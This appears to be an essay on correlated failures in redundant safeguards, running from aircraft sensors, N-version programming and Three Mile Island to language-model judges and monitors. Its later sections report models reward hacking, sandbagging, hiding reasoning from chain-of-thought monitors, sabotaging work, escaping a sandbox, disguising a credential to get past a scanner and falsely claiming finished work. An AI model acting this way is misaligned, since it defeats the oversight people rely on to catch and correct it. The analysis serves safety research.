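On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on flight 888T from Perpignan crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes the flight as one to check the aircraft's systems.

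The A320 has three sensors for its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The flight computers use the sensor readings to keep the angle below a safe limit.

Three days before the flight, a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. FlightGlobal reports that water entered at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to Albright, whose case study draws on the official report, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving between 15:04 and 15:06 and then stayed at almost identical angles.

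About 40 minutes later, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft at low altitude. *Hands across the sea*, a 2011 BEA paper, says the crew were demonstrating the protections rather than checking them. The computers should have stopped the aircraft from approaching a stall, but *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the ice had disabled this protection. The aircraft stalled and the crew did not recover it. The third sensor was apparently still working when the stall warning sounded.

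Three sensors normally protect against the failure of one, because the two that agree are probably right. Here the two agreed because both had frozen. Any majority rule would have kept their readings and rejected the third.

In 2014 a flight computer did this on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain. BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, reports that it rained during take-off and that sensor 1 was stuck at 4.2° eight minutes later. Readings from two frozen sensors made the computer push the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* recounts that the computer later rejected the data from the third sensor, which had not frozen, because it differed from the other two. The crew switched off one of the two remaining air data units, which left the computer without enough data to keep the protection active.

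The same kind of shared fault thus caused a missed alarm over France and a false one over Spain. Voting protects against neither, because it relies on sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors independently froze on one flight in 1,000, two or more would freeze together on about three flights in a million. But if a careless rinse also blocked two sensors on one flight in 10,000, that alone would add 100 flights in a million. Making each sensor less likely to freeze on its own would barely reduce the total.

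### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers often try to avoid shared flaws by building the same thing in different ways. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Copies of one program would all repeat the same mistake, but engineers hope that separate teams will make different ones.

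In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

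The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The table compares their joint failures with what the individual failure rates imply under independence:

| Failures per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more of the 27 versions fail | 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more fail | Fewer than 1 | 704 |
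| The average three-version vote fails | About 1 | About 40 |

A majority vote of three versions failed about 40 times per million, compared with 700 for a single version. But a designer who assumed the versions failed independently would have predicted a failure rate about 40 times too low.

The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. This may partly explain the joint failures, since programs can fail together on inputs that everyone finds difficult, even if the programmers never spoke. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other, so the joint failures didn't come only from a shared teacher or classroom.

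Counting shared mistakes in the code predicts shared failures poorly. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when numerical precision is limited. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but two or more of these versions failed on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that some apparently unrelated mistakes, in different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs.

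The experiment led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that the study was small and its classroom process casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

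In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. A later NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 versions from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team, which included one of their critics, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

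They had the stronger argument, because their critics offered no measurement that supported independence. But their study doesn't show how large the correlation would be in bigger programs or among professional programmers. It also doesn't show that diversity is a waste of money, since voting did reduce failures. Spending the money on testing might have prevented more failures, but the experiment didn't compare testing with voting.

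Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments can't justify assuming that separate programs fail independently. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so nobody can run a pair of programs for long enough to observe their joint failure rate. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives the correct joint rate only if the programs fail independently, and that assumption is untested.

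### Language models as judges

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with this. Developers also use language models to judge the work of other models. In both cases, using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

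| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

This matters for voting because two models that choose the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right. It isn't the correlation ρ from the joint miss formula, though, because it doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong.

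Using models from different companies helped only slightly. On the HELM data, being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers. Accuracy mattered more. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74% agreement. Some of this agreement could be an artefact of the test, because if the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will be marked as sharing an error.

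Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Shared errors can raise the scores this produces. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the judge gets 20 wrong and another model gets 30 wrong, including 15 that the judge also gets wrong. The judge rightly marks as correct the 65 answers that both models got right. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15 questions they both miss, the judge also marks nine wrong answers as correct, for a score of 74%. If they match at the chance rate of one third, the judge marks five wrong answers as correct, for a score of 70%, which happens to be the other model's true accuracy.

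In the actual data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they couldn't give credit for right answers to questions they had answered wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that is closer to ρ. They started from an existing measure called *error consistency*:

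k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on 82% of questions, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 87.4%, then k = 0.054 ÷ 0.18 = 0.3. When two models are equally accurate, k equals the correlation ρ between their errors, so these two would both be wrong on 3.7% of questions. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

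They then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, partly because similar models were often accurate as well. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge approved 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

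Similarity tended to affect scores less when the judge was larger. But when Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar errors, even across developers. A stronger judge may therefore be less biased towards similar models but still miss more errors because it would make the same ones.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and the models they tested are much weaker than those available in late 2026. Neither study shows how often two monitors would overlook the same harmful action, but both give good reason to measure joint errors on the actual monitoring task before relying on a second model, even one from a different company.

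Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. Most of that relationship disappeared once they controlled for the gap in accuracy, but some remained.

### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

Sometimes a team knows that two estimates may share errors but not how strongly those errors are correlated. For example, when two robots repeatedly exchange position estimates, each gets back some of its own earlier information, mixed with new information from the other. If a robot treats the incoming estimate as independent, it counts the same evidence more than once, and its own estimate becomes overconfident.

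*Covariance intersection*, which Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, is a cautious rule for this situation. Suppose the estimates a and b have covariance matrices A and B, which give the variances of their errors and how those errors vary together. The combined estimate c and its covariance matrix C are:

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

The team chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make C as small as possible, usually measured by its trace or determinant. The ordinary rule for independent estimates gives both sources a weight of 1, but here the weights add up to 1, so evidence that appears in both sources is never counted twice. If A and B don't understate the errors of the separate estimates, C doesn't understate the error of the combined estimate, however correlated those errors are.

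Covariance intersection is less precise than the ordinary rule. For the earlier thermometers, with variances of 1 and 4, the ordinary rule gave a combined variance of 0.8. The best choice in covariance intersection is ω = 1, which gives the worse thermometer no weight and leaves the variance at 1. With redundant readings of a single number, covariance intersection never improves on the better reading, because the result must remain valid even if the other reading adds nothing new.

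Complementary signals keep more of their value. In the aircraft example, the same formula works with the information matrices of the GPS and the airspeed sensor in place of A⁻¹ and B⁻¹. Setting ω to ½ halves the total information, so the variance doubles from 1 to 2 for ground speed and from 2 to 4 for wind. The wind estimate is less precise, but neither instrument could provide one alone. The variance of 4 is justified because it is the true variance if the GPS reads too high by exactly as much as the airspeed sensor reads too low.

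Two monitors can't both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. If each misses 10% and the team doesn't know how their misses are correlated, it can safely claim only that the pair misses no more than 10%.

Covariance intersection wouldn't have protected against the frozen sensors on flight 888T. Their errors were far larger than any normal variance would suggest, so A and B would have been wrong. To find such faults, a system has to compare readings and decide what their disagreement means.

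### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If two signals disagree, one of them may be faulty, or both may be working correctly and the problem lies in one signal's blind spot. For example, a patient might have a normal oxygen saturation of 98% but a high exhaled carbon dioxide of 80 mmHg. The capnograph may be broken, or the patient may be breathing too little while receiving extra oxygen. A doctor who assumes the high reading is an error could miss the inadequate breathing, because the extra oxygen keeps the saturation normal.

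Engineers look for faults by calculating *residuals*. A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that a model or other readings predict for it. Apart from noise, it should stay close to zero when the sensors and the model are right. In the train example from the previous section, the GPS position was 5 metres beyond the prediction. The variances of the prediction and the reading add up to 20 square metres, so the residual has a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres and a difference of 5 metres is not unusual. A difference of 20 metres would strongly suggest that something was wrong.

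With two redundant sensors, a fault shows up only as a difference between their readings. If one thermometer shows 20 degrees and the other 25, at least one must be wrong, but the difference is the same whether the first reads 5 degrees too low or the second reads 5 degrees too high. A third thermometer that shows 20 suggests that the second is wrong. Two sensors are therefore enough to detect a fault, but locating it takes three, and works only if no more than one of them is faulty.

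A *fault-signature table* lists the pattern of residuals that each fault should produce. The table below is an example for three angle-of-attack sensors. The last column compares sensor 1 with a rough prediction from the aircraft's speed and weight, since an aircraft in steady flight needs a larger angle of attack when it flies more slowly.

| What is wrong | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 1 and 3 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Sensor 1 and the prediction from speed |
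|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Sensor 1 | Differ | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Sensor 2 | Differ | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| Sensor 3 | Agree | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Sensors 1 and 2, stuck at the same angle | Agree | Differ | Differ | Differ |

Without the last column, a fault in sensor 3 looks exactly like two sensors stuck at the same angle. The three readings show that something is wrong in both cases, but a majority vote rejects sensor 3 each time. The speed distinguishes the two cases because it comes from a different kind of instrument, which a blocked vane doesn't affect. However, the prediction is less accurate during manoeuvres, and something like severe icing could affect the speed sensors as well.

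The crew of flight 888T had a similar clue. They kept slowing past the speed at which the protection would probably have activated if it had been working. Flight Safety Foundation reports that they did not know ice had blocked the sensors.

A set of signals can distinguish every state and still provide no way to detect a faulty reading. For linear readings with no constraint from a model, the number of independent residuals is the number of readings minus the rank of the stacked matrix. The GPS and the airspeed sensor give two readings, and their matrix has rank 2, so there are no residuals. Any pair of readings fits some ground speed and wind, even if one instrument is badly wrong. A second GPS receiver adds one residual, but that residual compares only the two receivers, so it can't reveal a fault in the airspeed sensor. To check that sensor, the pilot needs a second airspeed sensor or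 independent information about the wind.

The fault-signature table should also include unusual states in which every instrument is working, because if it lists only faults, the team will treat every disagreement as a fault. For example, a hospital's table would need a row for a patient who is breathing too little while on extra oxygen. A blood sample would distinguish this state from a faulty capnograph.

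### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

During the Three Mile Island accident, a light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The *Report Of The President's Commission* found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Operators therefore could not tell from the light whether the valve had closed or had stuck open after the command. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of an instrument showing the valve's actual position among the root causes.

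The water level was also misleading. The operators judged how much water was in the system from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. The open valve was at the top of the tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system was too full and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

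BTW Media lists several other readings that pointed to a leak. They are compared here with what an overfull system would normally show:

| Reading | Valve closed, too much water | Valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Valve light | Closed | Closed |
| Water level in the pressurizer | High | High |
| Pressure in the cooling system | High | Falling |
| Pipe leading from the valve | Normal temperature | Hotter than normal |
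| Sump in the reactor building | Normal | Filling |

The operators relied most on the two readings that could not distinguish these states. The valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so a hot pipe did not seem like new evidence. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes before they closed another valve farther down the pipe.

Several warnings are easier to explain away one at a time than all at once. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a valve is stuck open, which would certainly produce three unusual readings. If each reading has a 20% chance of occurring for some harmless reason, one of them raises the probability of a stuck valve to only 36%. An operator who considers each reading separately could reasonably dismiss it every time. But if the harmless reasons are independent, all three readings together raise the probability to 93%. They would be weaker evidence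 if one harmless cause could explain several of them, so the operator also has to check for such a cause.

Staff explained away another reading that afternoon. Instruments recorded a sudden rise in pressure in the reactor building when hydrogen from the damaged reactor burned. Exit78 recounts that several people in the control room heard a thud, but many apparently couldn't imagine what could raise the pressure so quickly in such a large building. Some attributed the reading to a stray electrical pulse, which could explain the instrument's trace but not the thud. Company employees looked at the graph again late the following day, after a coolant sample had shown massive amounts of radioactive material.

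## What each signal from an AI system shows and misses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Whoever runs it can record five kinds of signal:

- its actions and outputs
- its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers
- its *activations*, the internal numerical states it computes as it processes text
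- its *trajectory*, the full sequence of its steps on one task
- the combined records of many agents

These signals overlap more than a hospital's instruments do. For example, a trajectory includes the actions, and the model computes its activations from text that a monitor may also be able to read. The model also writes much of the evidence itself, so it can deliberately make it misleading.

The table lists six states that a monitor might need to recognise. Each has a harmless counterpart that can look the same on at least one signal.

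| State | What happens | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent gets a good score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests | The agent solves the task |
| Sabotage | The agent secretly damages its work or a safeguard | An honest mistake or an authorised change |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities | The model lacks the ability |
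| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises that it is in a test | The model takes the test for real use |
| Forbidden result from permitted steps | Each step passes the rules, but nobody would have approved the outcome | Similar steps with an acceptable outcome |
| Coordination between agents | Agents share information or instructions without permission | Agents work separately |

### Actions and outputs

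An agent can't delete a database or copy a secret file without leaving a record. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for a monitor to flag them without seeing the agent's reasoning.

Actions are weaker evidence when the harmful and harmless states differ only in why the model acted. If a model answers C when the correct answer is B, its answer is the same whether it didn't know or chose to fail. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does poor work on AI safety research. Someone who sees only its actions would struggle to tell whether it was holding back.

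### Chain of thought

The chain of thought can separate such cases because models often write down why they are doing something. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was given an impossible programming task and considered a trick to get past the tests. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was arguably cheating. In another run, a model tampered with the tests without any such remark and told the user that it had made the fix.

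A plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought is strong evidence of cheating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honesty. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model has to need written reasoning for complex tasks. The text has to be readable, reflect the computation behind the answer, and add something to what the model's actions already reveal. The monitor has to recognise harmful behaviour in the text.

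The third condition can fail in several ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. It may also hide information in its wording, which researchers call *steganography*.

Even honest reasoning doesn't always predict what the model will do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that in a set of runs likely to provoke attacks outside the challenge, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning, but often then attacked out-of-scope targets. A monitor therefore needs to see the model's actions to tell whether it stayed in scope.

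The reasoning text can also be missing. AISI received only summaries of the reasoning through the ordinary user interface, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

### Three ways to test a monitor

Guan and colleagues define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an honest explanation in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. The agent's text doesn't have to describe everything the agent computed, as long as the monitor can infer the property from it.

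To measure monitorability, the researchers need to know the right answer. They use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to recognise whether the hint influenced the model.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that route.
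- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did. If an impossible programming task passes its tests, for example, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to recognise this.

The main score, called g-mean², is:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

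This also means a high score doesn't guarantee useful alarms. A monitor that catches 99% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones scores 0.98, but if only one case in 10,000 is bad, about 99% of its alarms will be false. The score also gives missed bad cases and false alarms equal weight, so a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and flags 50% of good ones scores the same as one that catches 50% and flags 10%.

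Intervention tests need to adjust for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks a particular answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match it. The monitor gets the full detection score if it flags at least that share.

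This scoring is lenient because a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The example assumes that the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 80 of the 85 points.

### Reasoning compared with actions

Guan and colleagues gave monitors only a model's chain of thought, only its actions and final answers, or all of these. On average, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and monitors often failed at low effort settings, where models write little.

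The clearest misses came from tasks that models couldn't complete because their tools failed or information was missing. Some models claimed to have done the work anyway. A lie like that takes no planning, so there may be nothing about it in the reasoning.

The advantage of monitoring reasoning over monitoring actions also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for reasoning of the models compared, but a relatively high score for actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's own models look easier to monitor.

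More text can also mislead a monitor. While monitoring training runs, the researchers found a few cases in which the agent's final response fooled the monitor. These responses seemed written to impress the model that graded the agent. The researchers suggest studying how often monitors given different information make opposite mistakes, and possibly combining those monitors.

The team also trained models to write less revealing reasoning. When the training penalised any reasoning that made later actions easy to predict, the model wrote much less and eventually produced filler such as the single word "Weasel". The tests detected this easily. A second model received a penalty only for mentioning three specific topics, and its score fell on just one of 13 tests. A small set of tests could easily have missed that change.

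Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, didn't seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor in the two large training runs studied. OpenAI's results for Astra, less than a year later, were less encouraging.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same three kinds of monitor to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that didn't encourage Astra to hide anything, its chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths, while those that saw only actions did better.

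Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. But in some tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In one, researchers added a patient's own guess to a medical case. The guess changed Astra's diagnoses, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument.

The better results for actions don't necessarily mean that Astra behaved more openly. In some tests its final answers mentioned the hint more often, but in another, both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra was worse at hiding them.

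OpenAI also measured how well models could control their reasoning text. Researchers gave them instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the comparison used passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Davies and Bearman consider this kind of control a likely prerequisite for deliberately misleading a monitor, though it isn't evasion in itself.

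OpenAI doesn't know exactly why control increased, but is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly. Control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and was correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

The decline may be larger at some companies than at others. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro at comparable lengths, although it said the newer model was harder to monitor.

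### What monitors caught when Astra tried to hide

In other tests, the researchers told Astra to do something forbidden and, in most cases, to hide it. They removed this secret instruction from the record before a monitor read it.

| Forbidden task | Monitor that saw only reasoning | Monitor that saw the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, with no mention of monitoring | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
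| Attack the same target after learning that a monitor reads the reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal services | Missed more sabotage by Astra than by Sol | Missed almost none |
| Escape from a restricted environment and disable a monitor | Missed some escapes, especially at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it | Caught less than 11% | Caught almost none |
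| Do badly on programming tasks and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

In the second row, nobody told Astra to evade the monitor. It wrote much less reasoning once it had information about the monitoring, and none in some successful attacks, but the attack was still visible in its actions.

Actions and reasoning are therefore complementary signals for this kind of attack, but reasoning is less dependable than actions when the model has an incentive to hide what it is doing. Guan and colleagues found the opposite in their broader tests, where reasoning was the better signal. It was also the better signal for Astra in OpenAI's tests without deliberate hiding.

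The full record didn't protect against every form of sabotage. In one run, Astra sent work to a model that nobody was monitoring and presented the change as a narrow, permitted test alongside its real assignment. The monitor saw the action but accepted the explanation. OpenAI's production system also sometimes failed to give sabotage the top priority level, which alerts the security team immediately.

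When told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy on the questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, even when Sol had instructions to hide them, but missed most of Astra's.

The two columns for sandbagging aren't directly comparable, because the full-record figures come from the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which wasn't designed specifically to detect sandbagging. A specialised monitor with the full record might do better. OpenAI still concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

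### Does evasion stop where written reasoning begins?

OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. It bases this on an experiment in which Astra had to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while writing software. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them while writing the software, but a monitor with the full record always detected the unrelated mathematics.

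This is good evidence that Astra couldn't disguise long calculations as ordinary programming. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because much of the reasoning that helps with sabotage is also part of honest work. An engineer who maintains a backup system has to work out when it runs and which files it copies. An agent that wants to disable the backups can write the same analysis and leave out only its purpose. The mathematics test couldn't reveal this weakness, because any work on the secret problem was suspicious in itself.

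The limit on what models can do without written reasoning is also moving. AISI estimated that, without it, Sol can solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra can solve half of those that take people 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

Even a fixed limit would miss some important cases. Sandbagging, or deliberately choosing wrong answers, takes little reasoning and could make a dangerous model look safe. Astra also became harder to monitor on a monitorability test when researchers told it to do so, which means a model could distort the evidence about how well monitoring works.

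OpenAI notes that most of these results came from explicit instructions to misbehave, and that Astra seems less inclined than Sol to misbehave without them. Without instructions to attack the planted target, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of the hardest cases and Astra in none. That comparison doesn't depend on what either model wrote in its reasoning.

Other evidence for Astra's better behaviour does depend on its reasoning. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal programming tasks, judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the monitor were only half as likely to notice Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, the two models could misbehave at similar rates and still produce almost the same counts. The figures are encouraging, but they can't fully offset the loss of monitorability.

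### Activations and the information ceiling

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Researchers train it on examples of the state they want it to recognise. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe can need little extra computation and can raise an alarm before the model finishes an action.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a limit on what such a probe can add. Let O be everything visible to the monitor, A the activations and Y the state that the monitor wants to know. If O contains the model's entire input and the model is a fixed function f with no randomness in this step, then A = f(O) and:

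I(Y; A | O) = 0

The activations A give no further information about Y to someone who already knows the input O, because each input produces only one set of activations. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule h(f(O)) based on the visible input, which someone with a copy of the model could calculate. So a monitor can't use activations to distinguish two situations that have the same complete input.

This ceiling does not account for how easy the information is to extract. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people would find it easier to read "89 and 97" than to work them out. Similarly, activations may make it easy to recognise a pattern that a monitor overlooks in the text.

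Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought with several kinds of probe and a classifier that only counted words. On six of the nine tasks, at least one of these other methods beat GPT-5.2.

In one task, the monitor had to predict whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers determined the answer by running the model 50 times from the same point. On a subject outside its training data, every probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance and answered "yes" far too often.

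The word counter also beat GPT-5.2 on this task using only the text, so the information was available to GPT-5.2, which failed to use it. However, the simpler methods had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. Such labels are easy to generate for the end of a passage of reasoning but much harder to get for rare sabotage.

Gao compared monitors that used visible text with monitors that also used activations. With thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms, adding activations had mixed results:

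| What the monitor had to recognise | Visible text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 38% caught | 64% caught |
| Requests that a model would refuse | 61% caught | 72% caught |
| An agent about to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output | 2 of 38 caught | 1 of 38 caught |

The text monitor in the first row used only simple word patterns, so part of the improvement may come from a weak comparison. The other two text monitors also used forecasts from a larger language model. Activations showed no sign of helping with the hidden instructions.

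Activations can add new information when the monitor doesn't have the whole input, for example because it receives only a summary of the reasoning. They could also help if the unknown state is a property of the model itself. A model that can't answer a question could write the same text as one that can but withholds the answer. Their activations could still differ, because they are different functions of the same input. Gao's result applies to one fixed model, so it neither rules out a probe for sandbagging nor shows that one would work.

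### Evaluation awareness, written and unwritten

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found written signs of this recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

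Written awareness of being tested was less common in OpenAI's simulated programming tasks, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written awareness can't explain the whole difference.

*Unverbalised* evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't write down, could still explain some of it. These figures count a model as unaware if it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. A later model that mentions tests less often may recognise fewer of them, or it may recognise just as many and write about them less.

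A probe might separate these two cases, but it is hard to train. If researchers use written remarks to label the examples, the probe may learn to recognise only awareness that the text already reveals. They would need other evidence that the model recognised a test, such as a reliable change in its behaviour. OpenAI's measurements of Astra cover only written awareness, so they don't show how much silent awareness there is.

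OpenAI checked how realistic its simulations were by showing Sol pairs of real and simulated trajectories and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be expected if the two were indistinguishable. The simulations were therefore fairly convincing, but Sol was judging finished records, so the result doesn't show whether Astra recognised a simulation during the task.

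### Whole trajectories

A monitor that checks one action at a time can't recognise a harmful result that depends on several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and used it to post the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step.

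In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner recognised an access credential in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI uses this case to show how steps can look acceptable individually even when nobody would approve of the outcome.

A monitor could also have caught the second case by reading the model's comments or its reasoning, since the model openly explained in both that it was getting around the scanner. The trajectory would have mattered more if the model had kept quiet, because the blocked attempt, the change to the credential and the next attempt reveal its purpose only when seen together.

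OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the cases they missed to be low in severity.

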